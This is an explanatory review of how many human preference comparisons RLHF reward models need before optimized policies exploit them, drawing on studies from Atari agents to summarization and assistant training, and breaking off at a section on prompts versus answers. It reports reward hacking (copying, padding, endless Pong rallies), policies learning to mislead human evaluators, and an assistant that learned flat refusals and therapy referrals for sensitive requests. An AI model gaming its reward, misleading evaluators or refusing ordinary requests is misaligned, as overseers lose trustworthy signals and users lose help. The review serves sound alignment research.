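# How few human comparisons a reward model needs before policy optimization exploits it

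## How does a reward model learn from comparisons, and what does it mean to exploit it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give any answer a numerical score. The language model, called the policy during this training, then learns to produce answers with high scores. Comparisons take money and labelers' time, so developers have a reason to collect as few as they can. But a reward model trained on too few gives high scores to some bad answers, and training the policy against it tends to produce those answers. How many comparisons it takes to prevent this depends on how far the developer intends to raise the score and on what counts as enough.

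The method grew out of work on simulated robots and video games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of an agent's behavior and trained the agent on a reward learned from their choices. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the same idea to summaries of Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended it to general instructions and produced OpenAI's InstructGPT. A survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still presents this pipeline as the standard one, alongside newer methods such as direct preference optimization, which fit the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

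### From comparisons to scores

A comparison is one judgment of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers usually start with a policy they have already fine-tuned on answers written by people, sample several answers to each prompt, and ask a labeler to choose between them. A raw count of comparisons can overstate how much judging people have done. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Those 36 comparisons overlap heavily because they come from one person reading nine texts. When the team shuffled them into the data as if they were independent, the reward model overfit in a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch solved the problem.

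The reward model itself is normally a pretrained language model with its last layer, the one that predicts the next word, replaced by a layer that outputs a single number. To connect that number to a labeler's choice, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(labeler prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

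If two answers have equal scores, the labeler is equally likely to prefer either one. A score gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the labeler prefers the higher-scoring answer, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss is

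loss = −log P(the choice that the labeler made)

averaged over the dataset. Suppose the reward model scores A one point above B. If the labeler chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the labeler chose B, it is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. A reward model that scores every answer the same has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, on every comparison, and that is the figure to remember for pure chance. Each comparison also pushes on the score gap with a force equal to one minus the probability of the recorded choice. Comparisons that the reward model already predicts well hardly move it, while surprising ones move it a lot, and some of the surprising ones are labeling mistakes.

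The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Stiennon and colleagues dealt with this by shifting the scores so that those of the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero.

The formula also treats disagreement between labelers as a sign that two answers are close in quality. As the gap widens, the predicted chance that a labeler picks the worse answer shrinks toward zero. But people misread and misclick even on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a labeler answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of picking the better answer at 95%, however large the gap. Disagreement is common. The labelers who produced the InstructGPT data agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons.

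A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information. In the simplest version of a reward model, which Liu and colleagues set out, the score is a weighted sum of the features that the language model computes for an answer. Even a model as small as LLaMA 7B computes 4,096 features, so a few thousand comparisons must determine thousands of weights. In practice, developers train all of the model's parameters, which are far more numerous. Many different settings will fit the same small dataset about equally well, but they can give different scores to answers unlike any in it.

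### Optimizing against the scores

The proxy reward is the score that the policy trains to raise. The simplest way to raise it is best-of-n, which requires no training. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

Researchers measure how far such a procedure has moved the policy from its starting point by the KL divergence. One takes the answers that the optimized policy produces, computes for each the logarithm of how much likelier it has become, and averages. The unit is the nat; one nat corresponds to answers that are typically about 2.7 times as likely as they were at the start. For best-of-n there is a convenient formula:

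KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If we rank all possible answers by score from 0 to 1, a single sample is equally likely to land at any rank. The best of n samples lands at rank u with density n·u^(n−1), which is also the factor by which selection raises the probability of answers at that rank. Averaging the logarithm of that factor gives the formula. The distance grows slowly with n, from about 1.8 nats at n = 16 to about 5.9 at n = 1,000.

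For years, papers treated the formula as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is an upper bound. It is nearly exact when the n samples are unlikely to include the same answer twice, which is a reasonable assumption for a paragraph of text. For short answers, it can greatly overestimate the divergence. If a model has only two possible answers, equally likely, the true divergence cannot exceed 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases.

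The other common method is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy writes a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm raises the probability of whatever led to better scores than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) keeps each update small by clipping. Once an action is about 20% more or less likely than it was under the policy just before the update, the algorithm gives no further credit for moving it in that direction. Many small updates can still take the policy very far from where it started, because clipping limits only the change within each update.

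Developers therefore usually add a penalty for distance from the starting policy. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the quantity to maximize is

r(answer) − β · log(probability now / probability at the start)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was loses 2.3β points. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the term: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those that the reward model saw in training. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the penalty corrects none of the reward model's errors. It also holds the policy back where moving away would be a real improvement, and it offers less protection when the answers in the comparison data came from some other model to begin with.

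The same KL distance in nats does not represent the same amount of optimization for PPO as for best-of-n, so a KL figure means little unless the method is also given. Stiennon and colleagues found that when the two methods reached the same average proxy reward, labelers judged their summaries to be of similar quality, yet the PPO policy had moved further from its starting point.

### Replacing people with a gold reward model

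To find out when a policy starts to exploit its reward model, researchers have to measure the true quality of its answers at many points during optimization, for many dataset sizes. This is very expensive with human judges, because telling two similar policies apart takes many labels at every point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of human judges. They treated the scores of the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the true quality, called the gold reward, and used that model to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimized policies against them. Calculating the gold reward takes very little compute, so they could measure it at every stage.

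Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used this design in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues always marked the answer with the higher gold reward as preferred. Aouad and colleagues also ran a noisy version, in which they divided the gap between the two gold rewards by a noise scale, used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the result into a probability, and drew the label at random. With a gap of 1, the better answer has a 73% chance of being preferred at a noise scale of 1 and a 62% chance at a noise scale of 2.

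Simulated labels make controlled experiments possible, and most of what is known about scarce comparisons comes from them. They probably make results look better than human labels would. A gold model's labels don't contradict each other or get worse with fatigue, as human labels can. The gold model is also a language model, like the proxies, and Gao and colleagues name correlation between reward models as one reason their findings might not transfer. For example, if the gold and proxy models both overrate long answers, a policy that pads its answers scores well on both.

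The larger omission is the gap between what labelers choose and what people want, which Gao and colleagues treat as a separate source of overoptimization that their setup cannot capture. Collecting more comparisons brings a reward model closer to the labelers' choices, but it doesn't correct mistakes that the labelers make consistently.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this gap using human judgments for both training and evaluation. They trained a reward model on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users pick the better of two models' answers, and used PPO to optimize a policy that answered questions about long passages. Human evaluators, who had three minutes per question, approved of the policy's answers 9.4 percentage points more often after training, although the policy's correctness barely changed. On questions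 the policy got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted the wrong answer 46.7% of the time before and 70.2% after. More time per question would presumably have narrowed the gap, but paid labelers also work under time pressure.

Two recent papers cast doubt on whether labels record settled preferences. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between chatbot answers and then, on some trials, asked them to justify the answer they had rejected as though they had picked it. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps. This result is somewhat beside the point for reward models, because the swaps came after the choices, which are what a dataset records. It seems more worrying that the participants' choices matched the existing human labels for those pairs only 56.1% of the time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that removing the least consistent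 annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Who the labelers are and how carefully they work can evidently matter as much as how many comparisons they make.

### What overoptimization looks like

Plotted against KL divergence, the proxy reward and the gold reward start together at zero. The proxy reward climbs for as long as optimization continues. The gold reward climbs less steeply, peaks and then falls, in bad cases to below where it began. Overoptimization is the stretch after the peak, where the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. Gao and colleagues found this pattern under both PPO and best-of-n. Stiennon and colleagues had already seen it with human labelers, whose preference for the policy's summaries first rose and then dropped, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgments.

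Random error in the reward model does not by itself explain the fall. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed error. Choosing answers with high proxy reward then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors, in proportion to their variances. If the two vary equally, each point of proxy reward gained brings half a point of gold reward, so gold reward rises more slowly than proxy reward but never falls. Gao and colleagues make this argument and conclude that something else must cause the fall past the peak. They mainly suspect that the policy has moved to answers unlike those in the comparison data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the data, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the policy may then write answers far longer than any that a labeler saw. This is a problem of coverage, which is how well the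 answers in the comparison data represent those that the optimized policy will produce.

A policy can "exploit" its reward model without any intention. Even best-of-n can do this, though it only picks the answer with the highest score out of n. Because this selection raises the score whether or not the answers improve, a rising proxy reward is no evidence of progress. Wu trained a reward model on human comparisons after flipping half of the labels at random, which left nothing to learn, and used it for best-of-n. Its scores for the chosen answers rose steadily with n, but those answers scored no better than random picks under a reward model trained on the unflipped labels.

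### Three meanings of "enough comparisons"

In the weakest sense, a reward model has enough comparisons when it beats chance. Its held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons kept out of training on which it picks the preferred answer, is then above 50%, and its loss is below 0.69. Gao and colleagues saw very little improvement over chance with fewer than about 2,000 simulated comparisons. But these measures only cover answers like those in the dataset, and optimization searches beyond them.

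A more useful sense is that optimizing against the reward model produces a policy whose gold reward, at its peak, is higher than the starting policy's. The height of that peak measures how much the comparisons helped. This would satisfy a developer who could check true quality throughout training and stop at the peak, but few can, because those checks need the same expensive human judgments that were already scarce.

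In the strictest sense, a reward model has enough comparisons if gold reward peaks at or beyond the point where the developer has already decided to stop optimizing. Whether a dataset is large enough therefore depends on the plan as much as on the data. Suppose gold reward under best-of-n peaks at 4 nats. The reward model then has enough comparisons for best-of-16, at 1.8 nats, but not for best-of-1,000, at 5.9 nats, even if the answers at that point are still better than the initial policy's.

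## How many comparisons have projects with human labelers used, and where did exploitation appear?

Projects that trained policies on human judgments have used from about 700 to about 160,000 comparisons, and exploitation appeared in both small and large projects. None of the five teams below set out to find the smallest sufficient number, so their papers are more useful for seeing how reward models fail than for estimating how many comparisons would have prevented the failure.

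### Robots and video games

Christiano and colleagues collected about 700 human comparisons for each of eight simulated robot tasks and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games. A person took three to five seconds to judge a pair of clips, so labeling a whole task took between half an hour and five hours. The tasks have built-in scores, which the team hid from the agent and used to check its true performance. On the robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the built-in score, and human labels were usually only slightly less effective than simulated ones. On the Atari games, which were harder, human labels often did about as well as a simulated set 40% smaller, and in Q\*bert they never got the agent past the first level.

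The method also worked for behavior that has no built-in score. One of the simulated robots learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour. They could only judge success by watching the result.

Labelers made all of these comparisons during training, so they kept seeing clips of what the agent had recently learned to do. To test whether the timing mattered, Christiano and colleagues also ran a version using only comparisons from the beginning of training, when the agent had learned very little. This test used simulated labels, 700 for each robot task and about 5,500 for each game, and the results were poor. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, producing endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had captured only part of what earns points, and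 the agent maximized that part. The test used as many comparisons as the human runs, but none covered the later behavior that the reward model had to score.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found the same weakness in a reward model that had already worked. They used recordings of an expert player and up to 6,800 comparisons per game, about nine hours of labeling at their estimate of 750 an hour. In one experiment they froze the finished reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent against it from scratch. Although the new agent had a fully trained reward model from the first step, it did not do significantly better than the original in any of the nine games, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward kept climbing while the game score collapsed. The labels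 in this experiment were almost certainly simulated, since the team chose the best of several runs and had only one run with human labels.

Exploitation arose partly because the reward model's predictions matched the game score well over 1,000 steps but less well over 25, so in some games an agent could collect predicted reward when the game gave none. During ordinary training this exploitation doesn't last, because the labeler soon sees clips of it and marks them down. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen, although they saw temporary exploitation otherwise, especially with noisy labels. So 6,800 comparisons were enough for the agent whose behavior was being labeled but too few for a second agent learning the same game.

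Human labels brought another kind of failure, which continued labeling did not fix. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labelers marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score does not penalize death, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the labelers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes benefit from dropping the ball and getting an easy hit when play restarted. The labelers also made mistakes on 5% to 10% of comparisons, which did little harm in most games but considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge. In Pong at least, the number of comparisons mattered more with human labels than with simulated ones. Very few simulated labels were enough to solve the game, while the agent trained on human labels improved significantly between 3,400 and 6,800 labels.

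### Five thousand judgments for style, sixty thousand for summaries

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text, using a 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2. Labelers picked the best of four texts instead of the better of two. Each choice implies three comparisons, since the chosen text beat each of the others, but the three overlap as pairs from a ranking do. The counts here are of choices among four, so 5,000 choices contain 15,000 pairs.

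In the style tasks, the policy continued an excerpt from a book, and labelers chose the happiest or the most vividly descriptive continuation. The main runs used only labels collected before training. With 5,000 choices, people preferred the policy's text to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Policies trained on 20,000 choices beat those trained on 5,000 only 52% and 53% of the time. Collecting labels during training made little difference, and results got worse only with fewer than 5,000 choices. The team held the policies to 10 nats of KL divergence for happiness and 6 for description, so the results don't show what further optimization would have done.

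A simulated version of the happiness task suggests that 5,000 comparisons may not be enough. Ziegler and colleagues replaced the labelers with a classifier that scored how positive a text was, and optimized a smaller policy. The policy needed 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices to do nearly as well as one optimized directly on the classifier's score. The policies trained on human labels may also have had room to improve, in ways that labelers could no longer see when choosing between several cheerful continuations.

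Summarization used up to 60,000 choices, most of them collected while the policy trained, with the team refitting the reward model 19 times along the way. Labelers then compared policies trained on different amounts of data, and the results are hard to read:

- For Reddit posts, they preferred the 60,000-choice policy to the 15,000-choice one 79% of the time, but to the 30,000-choice one only 40% of the time.
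- For news articles, the 60,000-choice policy beat the 30,000-choice one 62% of the time and narrowly lost to the 15,000-choice one.

Ziegler and colleagues put much of this down to noise. Training runs varied considerably, and repeating them with human labelers was expensive.

The policy trained using 60,000 human choices had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the original text 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. However, they preferred the first three sentences of the text, a baseline that involves no learning, to the policy's summaries 55% of the time for Reddit posts and 60% for news.

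One good reason to reward copying is that copied sentences are usually true. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries of each kind and found that 26 of the copied Reddit summaries and 29 of the copied news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and did not mention copying. But this doesn't explain why labelers ranked the copies so far above summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that some labelers looked for copied text because it was quick to check. When choosing among four texts, labelers agreed with the researchers only about 40% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time. Chance agreement would be 25%.

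This was exploitation of the reward model only in a loose sense. Labelers did choose the policy's answers, as the reward model predicted, so the policy had exploited a habit of the labelers. The team concluded that low label quality had limited their results, and that collecting labels during training had made the problem worse, because by the time they identified a poor labeler, some of that person's answers might already have gone into the reward model.

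### People judge increasingly optimized summaries

Stiennon and colleagues, an overlapping team, responded by collecting comparisons in large batches between rounds of training. They trained their labelers, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback. Labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of a checked subset of comparisons. With this care, labeling the final dataset of 64,832 comparisons took thousands of hours. Even if it took only 2,000, that would be about 32 comparisons an hour, compared with 750 for Atari clips.

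The experiment in which labelers' preference rose and then fell used an earlier reward model, trained on about 47,000 of the comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to train a series of policies against it with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. The project's published examples of overoptimized text come from a policy about 250 nats from its starting point. They are long and poorly written, with many quirks, but a reader can still tell roughly what the post was about, so this failure is milder than the collapse in the Atari games.

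Much lighter optimization worked well. The final policies, optimized against reward models trained on the whole dataset, finished 14 and 18 nats from their starting points. Labelers preferred the smaller policy's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. So the 47,000 comparisons behind the earlier reward model were enough to produce a better policy, but a developer would still have had to watch for the point where further optimization made the summaries worse.

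The team also tested best-of-n with up to 2,048 samples, about 6.6 nats, and repeated the procedure with ROUGE, an automatic metric that counts words and phrases shared with a human-written summary. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level under ROUGE than under any of the learned reward models. Outperforming ROUGE is a weak test, but it shows that a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons can withstand a fair amount of selection.

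Reward models trained on the full dataset still made errors that a policy could exploit. Many of the Reddit posts ask for advice, and their summaries often end with a question. That pattern doesn't hold for one forum in the data, where people tell embarrassing stories. Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to the end of human-written summaries from that forum. The reward model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the version with the pointless question 66% of the time, while the one with 6.7 billion parameters preferred it only 25% of the time. But the larger model did worse when choosing between the post's title written once and the same title written twice. It preferred the repetition 42% of the time, against 15% for the smaller model. Both had trained on the same comparisons, so the number of comparisons alone didn't determine which mistakes they would make.

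### One half for training, the other for checking

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic studied a much broader task, open-ended conversation. Crowdworkers chatted with language models and chose between two replies at each turn, picking the more helpful reply when they were asking for help and the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behavior (red-teaming). The researchers collected about 140,000 comparisons this way. They then moved to weekly updates, in which crowdworkers chatted with new policies and the researchers used their judgments to train new reward models. About five weeks of these updates added another 22,000 comparisons.

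To check the policy without asking people to judge every stage, the team split the 140,000 comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half of roughly 70,000. They then trained the policy with PPO to raise the score from one reward model and measured its answers with the other. As long as both scores rise together, the policy has probably learned something that both halves of the data support. When the first score rises above the second, the policy has started to exploit errors specific to the reward model it trains against.

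The two scores stayed close until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, and then diverged. These samples are answers that the policy wrote and the reward model scored during reinforcement learning, not human comparisons, and the number would presumably change with the learning rate and other settings. Bai and colleagues repeated the test with reward models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters and found that larger ones were more robust on the same data.

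This method detects sampling error, the part of a reward model's error that would change with another sample of comparisons. It misses errors that both reward models share because the same crowdworkers labeled both halves and both models started from similar language models. For example, if crowdworkers favor confident answers over correct ones, both scores will rise as the policy becomes more confident. The team acknowledged this limit, which means exploitation may begin before the scores diverge. A gap between the scores shows that the training score overstates the gains, but quality may not have started to fall.

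Crowdworkers judged some of the later policies directly. Their preferences showed large improvements over training but did not match the predictions from the reward model's scores. Bai and colleagues traced a significant part of this mismatch to the policy's answers moving away from those in the comparison data.

The clearest case of exploitation in the project came from how the team collected the red-teaming data. Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Because red-teamers always continued the conversation from the more harmful reply, the data contained few examples of a thoughtful answer to a difficult request, and a flat refusal or a referral to a professional was enough to score very well. The project eventually had about 44,000 red-teaming comparisons, but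 more of the same kind would not have filled this gap. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training the policy on a larger share of ordinary requests for help, and they planned to have crowdworkers choose the best reply in future.

### The counts side by side

Recent human-labeled datasets are not necessarily larger than these. *HelpSteer2* (2024) introduced an open dataset in which people rate each answer from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) reports that it contains 10,679 prompts with two answers each. Equal ratings give no comparison, so the number of usable comparisons on any one quality is somewhat lower. Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), has over 40,000 human-labeled comparisons across a wider range of tasks and languages.

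The table gives only human judgments. It therefore leaves out the endless Pong rallies and the frozen Atari reward models.

| Source | Task | Human judgments | When people labeled | What the policy did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Simulated robots | 700 per task | During training | Came close to training on the real score |
| Christiano and colleagues | Atari games | 5,500 per game | During training | Improved in most games; stuck on the first level of Q\*bert |
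| Ibarz and colleagues | Atari games, with expert recordings | 3,400 or 6,800 per game | During training | Played passively in Montezuma's Revenge; poor results in Pong and Breakout |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Style of a continuation | 5,000 choices among four | Before training | Wrote text that people preferred 86–88% of the time |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Summaries | 60,000 choices among four | During training | Copied whole sentences |
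| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries | 64,832; about 47,000 in the optimization experiment | In batches | Improved at first, then got worse under heavy optimization |
| Bai and colleagues | Conversation | About 162,000; about 70,000 per half in the split test | In batches, later weekly | Training score pulled ahead after about 150,000 samples |
| *HelpSteer2* | General requests | 10,679 rated pairs | Fixed dataset | No policy; dataset only |
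| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | General requests, several languages | Over 40,000 | Fixed dataset | No policy; dataset only |

A developer who downloads one of the fixed datasets and adds no labels is in much the same position as Ibarz and colleagues with their frozen reward model, because no labeler will penalize the new exploits the policy finds.

The third column ranges from a few hundred comparisons for a robot to a few thousand for a writing style and tens of thousands for summaries. The task surely matters. Happy text is easy to recognize, and a language model has already learned most of what it needs to recognize it, while a good summary has to be accurate, complete and readable at once. But the projects differ in so many other ways that the column can't isolate the effect of the task, and its figures shouldn't be read as thresholds.

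The reward models also differed in how much training they had before learning from human comparisons. The Atari reward models were small image networks that started from random weights, so they had to learn visual features from a few thousand pairs of clips. Ziegler and colleagues started from GPT-2. Bai and colleagues used language models of up to 52 billion parameters and trained them on a large set of comparisons built from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before training them on crowdworkers' judgments. Their figure of 70,000 comparisons per half excludes that earlier training data. A modern base model might need fewer human comparisons than any of these projects used, or it might produce a policy that is better at finding the reward model's remaining errors.

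The labels themselves were not worth the same amount either. In the project of Bai and colleagues, crowdworkers and researchers agreed on about 63% of comparisons, against the 77% that Stiennon and colleagues reported. Suppose, for a rough calculation, that the researchers were always right. A yes-or-no answer that is correct with probability p then carries

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. That comes to about 0.22 bits at 77% and 0.05 bits at 63%, so it would take more than four of the noisier labels to match one of the better ones. The true gap is probably smaller, since conversations may be harder to judge than short summaries and the researchers disagreed among themselves too. Still, a difference of 14 percentage points in agreement can outweigh a doubling of the dataset.

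The projects also differed in the amount of optimization, which the table hardly shows. Ziegler and colleagues stopped their style policies at 6 and 10 nats, and might have found exploitation with 5,000 choices if they had continued to 250 nats. Stiennon and colleagues went that far and found exploitation with 47,000 comparisons. To find a threshold, a project would have to vary the number of comparisons and the amount of optimization together, over a wide range, and have people judge the results. The best-of-n test by Stiennon and colleagues came closest. It included two reward models of the same size, one trained on about three-quarters as many comparisons as the other. But the two datasets were too similar in size for the test to show much, and the team had improved its training settings between training the two models.

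## How quickly does accuracy improve with more comparisons, and what does accuracy predict?

Accuracy improves slowly with more comparisons. In two of the projects with human labelers, each doubling of the comparisons raised held-out accuracy by about one percentage point, so collecting ten times as many raises it by three or four points. Whether that gain is worth the money depends on how well accuracy predicts the quality of the optimized policy. Accuracy predicts best-of-n results fairly well and PPO results less well. A reward model can also reach decent accuracy by relying on a feature that a policy will quickly exploit.

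### One point per doubling

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 of their human comparisons. Doubling the data raised held-out accuracy by about 1.1 points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. Over the full ranges, that comes to a little over 3 points for the three doublings of data and about 11 points for the more than six doublings of model size.

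Bai and colleagues fitted a formula to their helpfulness comparisons, which also came from people. With P for the number of parameters in the reward model and D for the number of comparisons, it reads

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

The formula doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, but elsewhere the paper gives log(64) as about 4.2, which makes it the natural logarithm. Cutting D from 80,000 to 8,000 therefore lowers accuracy by 0.015 × 2.30, or about 3.5 points. A reward model with 52 billion parameters would drop from 71.5% to 68.1%. Halving the data lowers accuracy by about 1 point, very close to the figure for summaries.

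The two projects' results differ much more on the effect of model size. In the formula, doubling the parameters adds only half a point, so making up for the loss of nine-tenths of the comparisons would take a reward model about 140 times as large. At the rates Stiennon and colleagues found, it would take one about four times as large. Neither number is reliable enough to plan a budget around, because the trade-off between data and model size varies so much from one project to another.

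The formula is based on accuracies that Bai and colleagues recorded as each reward model went through the data once at a fixed learning rate. They did not train a separate model for each dataset size, so a developer with only 8,000 comparisons could tune the training for that amount and might do somewhat better than the formula predicts. The formula also gives an accuracy of 55% after a single comparison. This is more plausible than it seems, because the reward models had already trained on comparisons built from internet forums, but it is still a reason not to use the formula far below the range of the data.

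The trend also failed to hold when Bai and colleagues trained reward models on the summary comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues. Accuracy changed sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and those with a few billion, and no simple formula fit the results. Bai and colleagues suspect this has something to do with the 6-billion-parameter model that wrote the summaries. Even in their own data, the trend was less regular when they mixed the helpfulness and red-teaming comparisons.

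### Fifteen million pairs from forum votes

No one has paid labelers for millions of comparisons, but forum users vote on answers for free. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) took about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and marked the answer with more net votes as preferred. These votes come from people, but the voters did not necessarily compare the two answers side by side. The team trained reward models on these pairs, starting from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and measured their loss on tests from outside the forums.

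The result depended on what the test measured:

- **Planted flaws.** Some tests pair a good answer with one that contains an inserted factual error, drifts off topic or leaves something out. Loss on these fell as a power law for models of every size, meaning that each doubling of the data removed about the same fraction of it.
- **Objective correctness.** Other tests use questions in mathematics, coding and science, or instructions whose fulfillment a program can check. The 72-billion-parameter model improved steadily on all of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, and the smallest model did not improve on any.
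- **Subjective preference.** On choices by users of Chatbot Arena, ratings from the trained annotators of *HelpSteer2* and judgments by GPT-4, loss soon stopped falling or began to rise. Going from 7 to 72 billion parameters made no notable difference.

The subjective result is a problem because developers most need a reward model for subjective judgments, since a program can often check code or arithmetic directly. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the forum data made the reward models give less weight to style, while some of the tests still favored it. When they adjusted statistically for length and formatting, the larger model scored higher than the smaller one. More data still brought no improvement, which they don't explain.

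Their analysis of length shows that a reward model learns early to favor longer answers. On held-out forum pairs in which people had preferred the longer answer, accuracy reached 82% very early in training and then held steady. On pairs in which people had preferred the shorter one, it began at only 57% and climbed slowly for the rest of training. Voters tended to favor longer answers too, but the reward models' choices followed length more closely than the votes did, and this excess shrank as the data grew. With little data, then, a reward model relies on whatever surface feature usually goes with the better answer, and it needs many more comparisons to learn the exceptions.

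Wang and colleagues infer from the tests with planted flaws that the weaknesses policies exploit may come from too little training data. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. The flawed answers in those tests were fixed, whereas a policy under optimization keeps moving toward whatever its own reward model overrates. A direct test would vary the number of pairs and the amount of optimization together.

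They came closest by having reward models from different stages of training pick the best of 256 answers, which is about 4.5 nats of optimization. An AI judge then scored the chosen answers. On Arena Hard, a benchmark whose instructions to the judge ask for concise answers, the largest reward model kept improving until it had seen about 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, where the raw scores strongly favor longer answers, it did best after only 600,000. Because they always used 256 samples, neither result shows whether more data delays overoptimization. They also showed that training on forum data is a useful starting point for reward models that then learn from small human datasets.

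### Disagreement sets a ceiling

These curves look so flat partly because the held-out labels contain mistakes and disagreements. On summaries of news articles, Stiennon and colleagues found that two labelers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. Their reward model with 6.7 billion parameters agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, even though it had trained only on Reddit posts. The closeness of these figures does not necessarily mean that the model had no room left to improve.

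That conclusion holds only if labelers all agree on some pairs and choose at random on the others. In that case, no reward model can match their choices more than 66.9% of the time. If labelers are instead equally unreliable on every pair, and each picks the better summary with probability p, then two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.669 when p is about 0.79. A reward model that always picked the better summary would then match a labeler about 79% of the time. The true ceiling is somewhere between 67% and 79%, and it can't be determined from agreement between labelers alone.

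Label noise also makes measured gains smaller than true gains. If each held-out label is right with probability 0.79, a reward model whose true accuracy rises by 1 point gains only about 0.58 points on those labels. A measured gain of 1.1 points would then correspond to a true gain of nearly 2 points. The learning curves therefore probably understate how much reward models improve with more data, but the correction is far too small to make the improvement fast.

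Random errors in the training labels do less lasting harm than systematic ones because opposite mistakes tend to cancel, so a reward model trained on many labels can be more accurate than a typical labeler. In a sample of about 320 comparisons, the largest reward model that Bai and colleagues trained agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it had learned only from crowdworkers' labels.

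### More prompts or more answers

Ten thousand comparisons can cover ten thousand prompts once each or one thousand prompts ten times each. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, compared the two approaches using about 11,000 mathematics questions. In one series, they kept all the questions and varied the number of solutions to each from 5 to 40. In the other, they kept 40 solutions per question and increased the number of questions, starting with an eighth of them. They then used each reward model to choose the best of 4 or 64 solutions to new problems.

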